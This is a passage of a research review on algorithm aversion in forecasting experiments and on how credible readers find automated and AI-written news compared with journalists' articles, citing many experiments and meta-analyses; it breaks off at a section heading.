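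The drop was much bigger when people forecast MBA students' performance (Study 1) than when they forecast airline passenger numbers (Study 3b). Phi, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes, can be calculated from the paper's test statistics. For the comparison between people who saw both sets of forecasts and people who never saw the model, phi is about 0.38 in Study 1 but only 0.15 in Study 3b. The MBA model missed by an average of 23 percentiles in the practice round, so its errors were hard to overlook, whereas the airline model was usually close. That fits the idea that visible mistakes cause the aversion, although the samples also differed, with one from a university lab and the other from Mechanical Turk.

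Choosing the worse forecasts cost participants a small amount of real money. In Study 1, they would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own.

### Why a machine's mistakes might count for more

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She goes on trusting her own judgment, but if her GPS had suggested the detour, she might well stop using it.

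Their confidence ratings support this. In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model perform significantly lowered confidence in it, while seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of them. After seeing the model perform, people were about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, and most of those who rated the two equally bet on the human.

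In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts also expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched the model lowered their estimate for it to 15, and people who had seen their own results lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, so by this measure participants were no harsher on the model than on themselves. The estimate for the model fell by more states because it started higher.

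They also still expected the model to make perfect forecasts more often than they would, yet many bet on themselves. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. So a belief that the model was worse can't fully explain why people bet on themselves.

People may see a fixed formula's mistakes as permanent. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but rated the model as better at weighing information consistently. Someone who expects a person to learn from an error and a formula to repeat it has more reason to worry about the formula's error. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings only for exploratory purposes and didn't test whether the beliefs drove people's choices.

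In *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016), Dietvorst proposed instead that people treat their usual method, normally human judgment, as the default and then decide whether the alternative is good enough to replace it. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, they judge the algorithm against a performance target when they should compare it with human judgment. In one study, participants who had learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

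The bonuses in the MBA study show how this could mislead someone. Average earnings were $1.78 over ten forecasts, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles, so the model came that close about 18% of the time. An admissions officer who wants forecasts to be that close at least half the time would reject the model. She never holds her own forecasts to that standard, though they would probably be that close only about 14% of the time.

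*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, a later account from the same school, Chicago Booth, suggests that people may pick a human because they hope for a perfect forecast, even if that means accepting worse forecasts on average. This is hard to reconcile with Study 3b, in which every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. The hope of perfection may matter elsewhere, such as with self-driving cars, but it doesn't explain the choices in Study 3b.

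### Letting people change the forecast

People might also resist an algorithm because using it means giving up control. Sunstein and Gaffe put a desire for agency first in their list of causes, which also includes moral discomfort with judgment by machine and the belief that some experts know things an algorithm can't. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use a model they knew was imperfect.

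They asked 288 people to predict how high school seniors had done on a standardized math test, and told them that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own, 32% chose the model. That share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 students.

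How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. The model was typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so a change of 2 could do little to correct it, and participants probably valued having a say more than the chance to fix errors.

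A third study tested whether the benefit would last after participants received feedback. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group used the model in some form. Of those who had been free to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. The researchers caution that people in the forced group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't learned how poor their own forecasts would be.

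Adjustments can make a good forecast worse. In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left them alone (18.2). Those who adjusted as much as they liked missed by 20.3, and those who ignored the model missed by 24.5. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but participants randomly offered the limited option also did better than those offered the unlimited one. Allowing small adjustments therefore seems worthwhile if people would otherwise ignore the model.

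*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also includes a result that suggests the desire for control may not be specific to machines. In a supplementary experiment, about 2,000 people chose between their own forecasts and those of either the model or another participant. Everyone was told that this other forecaster missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model from 46% to 69% and use of the other participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%, a nearly identical increase. People seem to dislike handing a decision over to anyone, though in this experiment they were about twice as willing to hand it to the model as to a stranger.

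*Putting a human in the loop* found a smaller version of the same effect among participants who already tended to prefer the algorithm. They learned that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate on average, and chose the algorithm's recommendations 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points, but accuracy fell.

### Doubt about algorithms or confidence in oneself

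The main reply to the case for resistance is that, as Logg and colleagues observe, participants in the 2015 studies who had no performance data either preferred the model or were indifferent. In Study 3b, for example, 54% of people who had seen no forecasts chose the model's forecasts over their own, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Dietvorst and colleagues agree, writing in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that most participants had chosen the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. Later papers that cite the 2015 study as proof of a general aversion leave that condition out; *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* quotes several of them.

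Logg and colleagues then tested how much of the apparent aversion came from people's confidence in their own judgment. Their Experiment 3 reused the airline task from Study 3a and its description of a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts." The 403 participants saw no earlier forecasts. Roughly half chose whether the model's estimate or their own would determine their bonus, and the rest chose between the model's estimate and another participant's. Everyone chose before making an estimate or learning which state it would be about.

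When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people chose the model's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. The model was the same in both cases, and people were about equally confident in it, at 3.7 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. They rated their confidence in their own estimates at 2.9 and in another participant's at 2.5. Participants can't be more accurate on average than other participants, so at least some of that extra confidence in themselves was misplaced.

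Overconfidence is probably not the only reason people picked themselves, because on average they still rated the model well above their own judgment. Some may have wanted to do the task themselves instead of leaving it to a formula, especially with at most a dollar at stake. Experiment 3 can't separate these motives, but Study 2 of the 2015 paper provides some evidence that confidence matters. All 206 participants in that study saw both the model's forecasts and their own, and the researchers varied the payment rule. When a forecast only had to fall within 20 percentiles of the truth to earn a bonus, fewer people chose the model than under the stricter rules. They were no less confident in the model but more confident in themselves (3.2 out of 5, against 2.7), which statistically accounted for their choosing the model less often.

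Self-confidence may also explain some of the hostility that Meehl met. He was asking clinicians to accept that a formula was better than they were, and people are least likely to favor a formula when the alternative is their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly suggest, in discussing their own results, that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace.

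But self-confidence doesn't explain why people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. In Study 4 of the 2015 paper, 354 people chose whether to bet on the MBA model or a past participant, so their own ability was irrelevant. They were more willing to bet on the model than people in Study 1, who could bet on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Logg and colleagues accept this finding.

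The two research teams therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Faith in one's own judgment lowers the share of people who choose an algorithm, and seeing its errors lowers it further. It is hard to say which matters more, because the two effects were measured in different experiments. In the airline task, the share choosing the model was 22 percentage points lower when the alternative was the participants themselves rather than a stranger, and about 14 points lower when they had seen the model's forecasts. The share also varied between studies of the same task. Among people who had seen no forecasts, 54% chose the model over themselves in Study 3b and 66% did in Experiment 3. That 12-point gap is nearly as large as the effect of seeing the errors, so the share who choose an algorithm in any single study is a poor guide to how averse people are in general.

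### Preferences without a forecast to make

Surveys can ask a broader range of people which decision-maker they prefer, usually for decisions that affect them rather than forecasts they could make themselves. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes one such survey of about 4,000 people, who each considered a decision such as whether they would get a bank loan or have to pay a traffic fine. After learning how accurate, fast and costly the human and the algorithm were, they could keep the decision-maker they had started with or switch. The University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions* reports that respondents split about evenly when the two were almost equally accurate, but when one was more accurate, 74% picked it.

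*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* found that when a human and an algorithm performed equally well on average, respondents were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human in a criminal justice scenario and 4.3 points more likely in a scenario about loans. These preferences are small enough that a modest advantage in the algorithm's accuracy might outweigh them.

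*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) also reports a preliminary finding that people were about equally divided when they made a simple choice between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. But *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that a strong majority preferred the human in all six countries studied. That study asked nationally representative samples about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. The even split may therefore depend on whom researchers ask and what the decision is about.

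*Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), an earlier version of the research, reports that a very brief account of the data behind the algorithm produced a large shift toward it. A similar account of the human's experience produced a moderate shift toward the human. When people read both, the shift toward the algorithm was again large. This gives some support to the view that resistance comes from not knowing what an algorithm does.

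But Sunstein and Reisch estimated in 2023 that at least a third of people had a clear preference that brief information did not change, and the 2025 paper again found a significant number of such people. A sentence or two about data is a weak test of how firmly people hold a preference, and a long record of accurate decisions might change more minds. The third also includes people who preferred the algorithm from the start, so not all of them are averse to algorithms.

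## The case that AI-written articles are as credible as journalists' articles

People resist algorithmic advice partly because they are reluctant to give up their own judgment. That reluctance matters less for news, because few readers could have reported the story themselves. But readers do have ideas about what software and journalists are like. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people often judge a text by cues, such as its byline, and that each cue brings to mind a heuristic, or rule of thumb.

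The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. If a newspaper says that software wrote its report on a company's losses, a reader might reason that software owns no shares and has no friends on the board, and decide that the report is fair before reading it. Readers who use this heuristic should see an article as more objective when it is credited to software than when it is credited to a journalist.

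Other rules in Sundar's theory favor the journalist. People trust experts (the authority heuristic), and they see a journalist as an expert on the subject. They also like to feel that they are communicating with another human (the social presence heuristic). Graefe and Bohlken point out that readers may therefore have conflicting reactions to automated news. If readers rate automated and human articles as equally credible, they may not care who wrote them, or their reasons for favoring each may cancel out.

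People in the five focus groups of *What If I Prefer Robot Journalists?* worried that AI news would contain errors, that nobody could see how it was made, and that it would be cold. They also thought it somewhat less valuable because it took less human effort, but they tended to see it as more objective. Researchers still start from the machine heuristic when they compare AI authors with human ones, as in *AI-reporters as the future of journalism?* (2025).

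The heuristic can mislead people. *Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2018) notes that software never gets tired and applies its rules the same way every time, but that its data may be wrong or incomplete and its rules may reflect the biases of the people who wrote them. For example, a template that reports only the home team's scoring chances will always produce a one-sided match report.

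### The first experiments

In 2014, Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University in Sweden published the first experiment comparing the credibility of articles written by software and by journalists. *For News Consumers*, part of Graefe's Tow Center guide to automated journalism, describes how he gave 46 media and communication students a recap of an American football game without a byline. Some read a journalist's version and the rest read one written by software. The students rated the software's text as more credible and the journalist's as more readable, but the differences were small, and the students couldn't tell which kind they had read.

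With about 23 readers per version, the experiment would probably have missed any difference in credibility smaller than about d = 0.8, a large effect, so it can't show that the two texts were equally credible. The students were also reading in a foreign language, which may have made the texts harder to tell apart.

In the same year, van der Kaa and Krahmer tested the effect of the byline alone. According to Graefe and colleagues, they gave 168 Dutch news consumers a software-written article about a soccer match or share prices, and credited it to either a computer or a journalist. Readers rated the article about equally trustworthy and expert under either byline. Van der Kaa and Krahmer suggested that readers might expect little from software and be pleasantly surprised, but expect a lot from journalists and be disappointed.

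Graefe and colleagues varied the real and the declared author separately in their German study, so they could test whether readers rate a journalist's article higher when they think software wrote it. In December 2014, 986 volunteers from a research panel each read one article about a second-division soccer match and one about a German carmaker's shares. For each topic, the researchers had one article from a news website and one from software that a German financial site was already using.

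Readers rated each article on a five-point scale. The credibility score combined ratings of how accurate, trustworthy, fair and reliable the article was, and the readability score combined ratings of how entertaining, interesting, vivid and well written it was. The averages were:

| Text and byline | Credibility, finance | Credibility, soccer | Readability, finance | Readability, soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
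| Journalist's text, credited to a journalist | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Journalist's text, credited to software | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Software's text, credited to a journalist | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Software's text, credited to software | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The journalists' articles scored 0.2 points lower on credibility when readers thought software had written them, which is the opposite of what the surprise theory predicts. The Tow Center guide reports another explanation from James Kotecki of Automated Insights, a company that sells news-writing software. He thought people who know an article is automated read it more critically and look for signs of automation.

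Still, the byline mattered very little. Its effect on credibility, converted from the correlations in the paper, was a d of about 0.1 in the journalists' favor. The text itself mattered more. Articles written by software scored higher than journalists' articles on credibility, by about 0.4, but lower on readability, by about 0.6.

Most of the software's lead in credibility came from finance, where its article scored about 0.5 points higher than the journalist's. In soccer, the gap was only about 0.2. The human-written finance article came from the website of a weekly financial magazine, and readers might have found another journalist's article on the same shares more credible. Still, readers in the study found some automated articles at least as credible as published human ones.

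Graefe and colleagues think the ratings were close because routine news consists mostly of facts. Software follows the same conventions as a journalist quickly writing up a match, so the results look alike. Readers did not much enjoy either version, and even the journalists' articles averaged slightly below the midpoint for readability. The researchers warn that the findings don't extend to subjects where journalists add interpretation or opinion. Their volunteers were also better educated than the German public, and 55% had a university degree.

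### Pooling the studies

In 2020, Graefe and Bohlken combined 12 experiments in a meta-analysis with 4,473 participants. Sports was the most common subject, followed by finance and politics. They left out Clerwall's experiment because it did not report effect sizes. Graefe had co-written two of the studies they included, which supplied 1,299 of the participants.

Across all the comparisons, readers found human-written and automated news equally credible, with a d of 0.0. But the average combines results that point in opposite directions. In the table, a positive d means that human-written news scored higher:

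| Type of comparison | Source credibility | Message credibility | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that varied only the byline or only the text | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Studies with true bylines on different texts | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| All comparisons | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The 0.5 comes from the experiments with switched bylines, and the 0.0 for message credibility comes from the experiments without bylines. University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms* describes a switched-byline experiment in which researchers credited the same article to either "Kelly Richards, Reporter" or "Automated Insights, Robot Reporter." Readers found it less credible under the robot's name.

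In the studies that used true bylines, readers rated automated articles as more credible than journalists' articles. This can happen even if a journalist's byline raises credibility, as long as a difference between the texts outweighs the byline's effect.

In the German data, averaged over both topics, a journalist's byline added about 0.1 points to an article's credibility. But readers rated the software's texts about 0.35 points more credible than the journalists' texts, so when both carried their true bylines, the software's articles were ahead by about 0.25 points. A researcher using the same 986 readers could therefore look only at the bylines and conclude that readers favor journalists, or look only at the correctly labeled articles and conclude that they favor software.

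The overall d of 0.0 is therefore poor evidence that readers find the two kinds of news equally credible, because it depends on how many studies of each type researchers happened to run. If they had run more experiments with switched bylines, the average would have favored journalists.

The better evidence for equal credibility comes from experiments without bylines, where the difference was d = 0.0. The standard error of 0.04 is small mainly because there were many readers, so it is a poor guide to how much the result would change with other articles. Graefe and Bohlken decline to draw conclusions from these comparisons because nobody knows whether the chosen articles were typical of journalists' or software's work.

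Graefe and Bohlken conclude that the effect of the byline supports the authority and social presence heuristics and contradicts the machine heuristic. They nevertheless tell news organizations not to worry too much that readers will find automated news less credible, provided that the articles are about as good as journalists' articles. The effect of the byline may be smaller than their estimate of 0.5. It was about 0.1 in the German study, the largest of the 12. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024), a later meta-analysis, found no overall effect on how people evaluate the news.

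### Readability effects that are too large

Graefe and Bohlken also report that readers rated human-written news as far more readable, with an overall d of 2.8. The effect was 1.8 when only the byline changed, 3.8 when only the text changed and 5.1 when articles carried their true bylines. These numbers are hard to believe. A d of 2.8 would mean that a random reader of a human-written article rates it higher than a random reader of an automated one about 98% of the time. It is also odd that changing only the byline would shift readability by 1.8 but credibility by 0.5.

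The German study, one of the five that measured readability, found much smaller effects. With true bylines, the journalists' articles averaged 2.9 and the software's 2.2. The paper's standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so d was about 0.8. With that standard deviation, a d of 5.1 would require averages 4.6 points apart, but a five-point scale spans only 4 points.

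The pooled figures may contain a calculation error. Graefe and Bohlken recorded standard errors, standard deviations or both from each study. In a large sample the standard error is much smaller, so dividing by it instead of the standard deviation would turn the German study's 0.8 into more than 10. This is a guess, but their coding sheet is public, so other researchers can check. They used the same formula for credibility, so the direction of those effects is safer to rely on than their exact size.

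Published criticism has focused on the articles that researchers chose. In *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation*, Stalph, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Thurman (2023) criticize one earlier study for comparing an automated factual sports report with a journalist's opinion piece. In other studies, researchers shortened the human-written articles to match the automated ones, or hired journalism students to write them. Many studies also used only one or two pairs of articles.

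Stalph and colleagues collected 12 local news stories, each in three versions: one written by a journalist, one generated from a template, and one that a journalist had developed from the template's text. All three versions used the same data and angle and covered the same place. The researchers removed the bylines and showed each of 4,734 British online news readers one article.

Readers found the journalists' articles easier to understand, rating them 46.1 on a 60-point scale compared with 42.9 for the automated ones. With a standard deviation of about 13, this difference is small (d ≈ 0.24). The difference in how well readers understood the numbers in the articles was slightly larger (d ≈ 0.31). Readers liked the versions about equally, and a journalist's edits did not make the automated articles significantly easier to understand.

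The study doesn't directly replicate the earlier ones, because understanding an article is different from finding it vivid or entertaining. But its 12 matched stories are a much better sample of articles, and its results suggest that template-written news was only somewhat harder to read. Graefe and Bohlken add that lively prose matters little in an earnings report, where people want the figures quickly, or in a report on a minor league match that nobody would otherwise have covered.

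### Articles by language models

Language models write more fluently than templates, so readers have less reason to find automated text dull. Researchers at two universities in Mainz showed more than 600 English speakers text written by people and by AI in different interfaces. According to the research news service idw, participants found the two kinds of text similarly credible whichever interface they used. They also found the AI's text clearer and more engaging, the reverse of what earlier readers had thought of template-written text. The study was about online information in general, so it is only indirect evidence about news.

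In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), a Swiss experiment, readers gave AI and human news articles similar ratings for quality before they learned who had written them. Outside experiments, people also often read AI news without a label. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) checked 100 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

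Several recent experiments have found that labeling a text as AI-written or human-written makes little difference to how credible people find it. In *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026), participants evaluated news articles or social media posts labeled as the work of an AI or a human. They rated AI-labeled and human-labeled texts about equally credible, except that they rated social media posts slightly higher when these were labeled as human-written. They used similar cues, and about as many, to judge AI and human authors. Their earlier attitudes toward AI did not affect their ratings.

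Attitudes toward AI did not predict the ratings, so the equal ratings are less likely to result from enthusiasts' high scores for the AI cancelling out skeptics' low scores.

Lermann Henestrosa, Greving and Kimmerle (2023) ran three preregistered experiments with a science article, a more demanding text than a match report. Readers found the article equally credible and trusted its author equally whether they thought an AI or a human had written it. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, measured 11 outcomes with 820 participants. The declared author had no significant effect on nine of them, and the other two favored humans.

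The exceptions in these studies all favor human authors, as one would expect if readers penalize AI authors slightly, but too little for single experiments to detect reliably. The results are good evidence against a large penalty, but they don't rule out a small one.

Readers can also rate AI and human journalists as equally credible overall while favoring the AI on one quality and the human on another. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment on political news, people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted them less. Someone may believe that an AI has no political motive and still doubt that it can judge which facts matter.

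The machine heuristic therefore seems to hold for perceived bias but not for trust. The German credibility scale averages ratings of fairness with ratings of accuracy, trustworthiness and reliability. A scale like this could show no difference between AI and journalists because higher ratings for AI on fairness offset lower ratings on the other items. Graefe and Bohlken's conclusion that the evidence contradicts the heuristic may be too broad for the same reason, since they pooled ratings of credibility rather than of bias alone.

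*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* reports two preregistered American experiments in which 1,197 participants read an article about gun regulation. In both experiments, an AI byline weakened the hostile media effect, which is the tendency of people with strong views to see news coverage as biased against their side. But the byline helped only among people with negative or moderate attitudes toward AI, not among those who already liked it.

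This result is strange if the machine heuristic is right, because people who think well of AI should be the most likely to believe that it is objective. It also differs from Ptaszek and Metzger's finding that attitudes toward AI made no difference, although they measured credibility rather than perceived hostility. The byline seems to make a divisive article look less hostile to some readers, but general faith in machines may not be the reason.

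The most favorable claims for AI news come from *The impact of automated journalism on media bias, accuracy, and public trust* (2026), in which Yan Li of the Shenzhen Party School surveyed 467 Chinese readers aged 18 to 35. Fiedorek (2026) reports in *Who trusts articles written by artificial intelligence?* that the more often people read AI news, the less bias they saw in it. People who trusted AI more also thought its articles were more accurate, and liberals were more inclined to trust automated news than conservatives were.

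The results described in Fiedorek's article don't establish its opening claim that young readers trust machines more than human writers. They come from comparing people who read a lot of AI news with people who read less of it, whereas a fair test would compare ratings of AI articles with ratings of journalists' articles. Perceptions of bias could also influence how much AI news people read, rather than the reverse, since people who already consider AI neutral have more reason to read it.

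It is also unclear whether the answers reflect anything particular to China. In *When algorithms meet journalism*, Zheng, Zhong and Yang compared American and Chinese readers in 2018 and found their views of automated news more alike than different. But the study had only 91 Chinese participants and predates news written by large language models, so young Chinese readers may now see AI news differently.

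## The case that readers trust an article less when told AI wrote it

A single experiment can easily miss a small penalty for AI authors, but two later meta-analyses found one. Each included more than twice as many studies as Graefe and Bohlken's.

Sai Wang and Guanxiong Huang pooled 30 experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (*Communication Research*, 2024). Readers found news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it. Wang and Huang analyzed evaluations of the news separately from credibility and found no overall effect on them. But believing that a machine was the author did lower evaluations when the story was about social or political matters rather than the environment. It also did so when a machine really had written the text.

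In 2026, Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 effect sizes from 31 studies that compared AI labels with human ones. They found that AI labels lowered both source credibility and message credibility by a small but statistically significant amount. Of the three factors they tested that might change the size of this effect, only actual authorship made a significant difference, with a larger effect when a human had written the text. The other two, how far the topic involved values and the readers' "source orientation" (roughly, whom or what they have in mind as the source), showed trends in the expected direction that could easily be chance.

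*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) gives one of the best single estimates of how small the labeling effect is. Most experiments on AI labels use volunteers from online panels, but this one used a panel of British adults recruited from randomly selected postal addresses. The 3,861 participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a round "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

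The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy. It did not significantly change their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation online.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether readers are especially suspicious of persuasive articles attributed to AI. Lermann Henestrosa, Greving and Kimmerle had found that readers thought positively or negatively slanted texts were less credible than neutral ones, particularly under an AI byline. So half of the participants in the British experiment read a one-sided article, "UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK," and the rest read a balanced one that also covered the drawbacks.

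The label's effect on perceived accuracy differed by only 0.02 points between the two versions (p = 0.74). This doesn't support the idea that people penalize AI more for advocacy, but it doesn't rule it out, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.14 points either way, nearly as large as the penalty itself.

### Reviews that count results

The main evidence against a general penalty for AI authorship comes from Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of 47 studies. They sorted the results by direction instead of averaging them. Of the 28 studies with a usable result on how AI authorship affects credibility, 9 were mixed or depended on conditions, 8 showed no effect, 6 favored AI and 5 favored humans. Of the 15 studies with a usable result on trust, 6 showed no effect, 5 were mixed, 4 showed lower trust in AI and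 none showed higher trust. Licenji and Hoxha conclude that there is no uniform "AI penalty."

Counting results this way can easily hide a small effect. The median study in the review had about 336 participants. With two groups of 168, an experiment would detect a true difference of d = 0.2 less than half the time, so most studies of a penalty that size would report no effect. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the samples.

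However, low statistical power can't explain why six studies favored AI. If every reader in every setting slightly preferred human authors, significant results in the other direction would be very rare. The review included both studies that changed only the byline and studies that compared articles by AI with different articles by people, so some of the six results may reflect differences between the texts. Licenji and Hoxha also suggest that readers may see automation as objective or efficient in routine reporting. The average penalty is therefore probably real, but it may be absent or reversed for some kinds of news.

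The review found even less evidence about disclosure, or telling readers that AI was involved. Only five studies had a usable result on credibility: two found no effect, two had mixed results and one found a positive effect. But the review's introduction cites four works for the claim that disclosure can lower trust or credibility, and none of them appears in its table of ten disclosure studies. Licenji and Hoxha may have classed some of them as studies of authorship, since a byline that credits AI also discloses its use.

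Null results might also arise because readers don't notice the byline. Waddell tested this by priming some participants to think about the source, but the declared author still had no significant effect on most ratings.

### Who really wrote the text

The two meta-analyses seem to conflict on how actual authorship changes the effect of an AI byline. The byline lowered evaluations more when a machine had written the text in the 2024 analysis, but lowered credibility more when a human had written it in the 2026 analysis.

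Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. In the German study of 986 readers, only the journalists' articles lost credibility under a software byline, which matches Kim and colleagues' result. Readability fell for both kinds of text, and by at least as much for the software's articles (0.2 points in finance and 0.3 in soccer) as for the journalists' (0.2 in both). This pattern is closer to the 2024 result for evaluations.

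James Kotecki suggested that readers look for signs of automation. If they do, they may find them in a templated text's prose but not in its figures. A journalist's article is more likely to include interpretation, which readers may doubt once they think software wrote it. But the gap in readability between 0.2 and 0.3 is small enough to be due to rounding, and the German study did not test this explanation.

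The disagreement may also arise because a meta-analysis compares different studies. Those that used human-written texts may differ from those that used machine-written ones in topic, date and text length. Varying the real author within one experiment is safer. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, did this with news headlines and found that labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings about equally whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

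### What readers think the label means

In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, from 2023, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half were originals and half were versions ChatGPT had written from the same articles. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the others rated how likely they would be to share them, both on six-point scales.

Labeling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.33). That is about 4% of the scale's range, similar to the result of the British experiment. The drop in willingness to share was smaller and not statistically significant. When the researchers mislabeled human-written headlines as AI-generated, the combined ratings for accuracy and sharing fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on which unlabeled headlines they used for comparison.

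Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written ones. The label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by about the same amount. A newsroom that used AI to write clearer headlines could lose the benefit by telling readers about it.

People did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false." Labeling a false headline as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, more than three times the AI label's combined effect on accuracy and sharing (0.17). The AI labels also did not significantly affect ratings of the unlabeled headlines or people's trust in news and journalists.

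Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment in 2024, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find out what readers thought the label meant. They gave some participants no definition of "AI-generated." Others read one of three definitions:

| Definition | What participants read about the journalist | What participants read about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Chose the topic and wrote the article | Improved the clarity and style |
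| Medium | Chose the topic and supplied the sources | Wrote a first draft |
| Strong | Nothing | Chose the topic and wrote the whole article |

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points compared with unlabeled headlines when participants saw no definition, and by 0.08 points when they read the strong definition, which said that AI did everything. It had no significant effect when they read the weak or medium definition. Participants given no definition reacted much like those given the strong one, so Altay and Gilardi concluded that people assume full automation unless told otherwise.

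The participants' answers support only part of this conclusion. On a seven-point scale, those given no definition tended to agree that "AI-generated" means AI wrote the whole article (5.1), but to disagree that it means AI chose the topic (3.3). Altay and Gilardi also write that people expected no human supervision, but none of the seven meanings they asked about mentioned supervision. A participant could believe that AI wrote the whole article and still expect an editor to have checked it.

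In *News bylines and perceived AI authorship*, Jia, Appelman and colleagues (2024) gave 269 people a news story about the safety of aspartame, an artificial sweetener. The byline credited a staff writer, AI alone, or a staff writer with an AI "tool," AI "assistance" or AI "collaboration." Participants also estimated how much AI had contributed. The University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* reports that the higher their estimate, the less credible they found the news. Steve Bien-Aimé, one of the researchers, said that people's judgments depended on how much work they thought the human had done, not simply on whether the author was AI or human.

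That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers assigned the bylines at random, but readers estimated AI's share themselves, and a low opinion of the article may have led them to estimate a larger share. Dolan (2025), in *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests*, describes participants who thought the writing was poor and blamed AI, even when the byline named only a staff writer.

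The "staff writer" byline was also a weak stand-in for a journalist. It gave no name, and some readers suspected that the newspaper was hiding its use of AI. Even readers who saw this byline thought AI had contributed to some degree. A comparison with a named reporter might have shown a larger drop in trust.

Dolan's article is about a second paper from the same project. That paper analyzed how the 269 people explained the bylines. Many of those told the story was "by AI" still assumed a person had been involved. One participant imagined a journalist typing in a few keywords and AI assembling text from the internet. People with more media literacy were more likely to think AI had done most of the writing. Participants' general attitudes toward AI made no significant difference to how they interpreted the byline.

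This result appears to contradict Altay and Gilardi, but the two are consistent if readers believe that AI writes the text while a person starts the process or checks the outcome. The penalty would then come from AI doing the writing rather than from the absence of people.

People also say they are more comfortable with news when humans do more of the work. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, on average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by a human. The survey measured comfort rather than credibility, and a reader might believe an AI's report but be uncomfortable with it because they want journalists to keep their jobs.

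### "Influenced," "assisted" and "generated"

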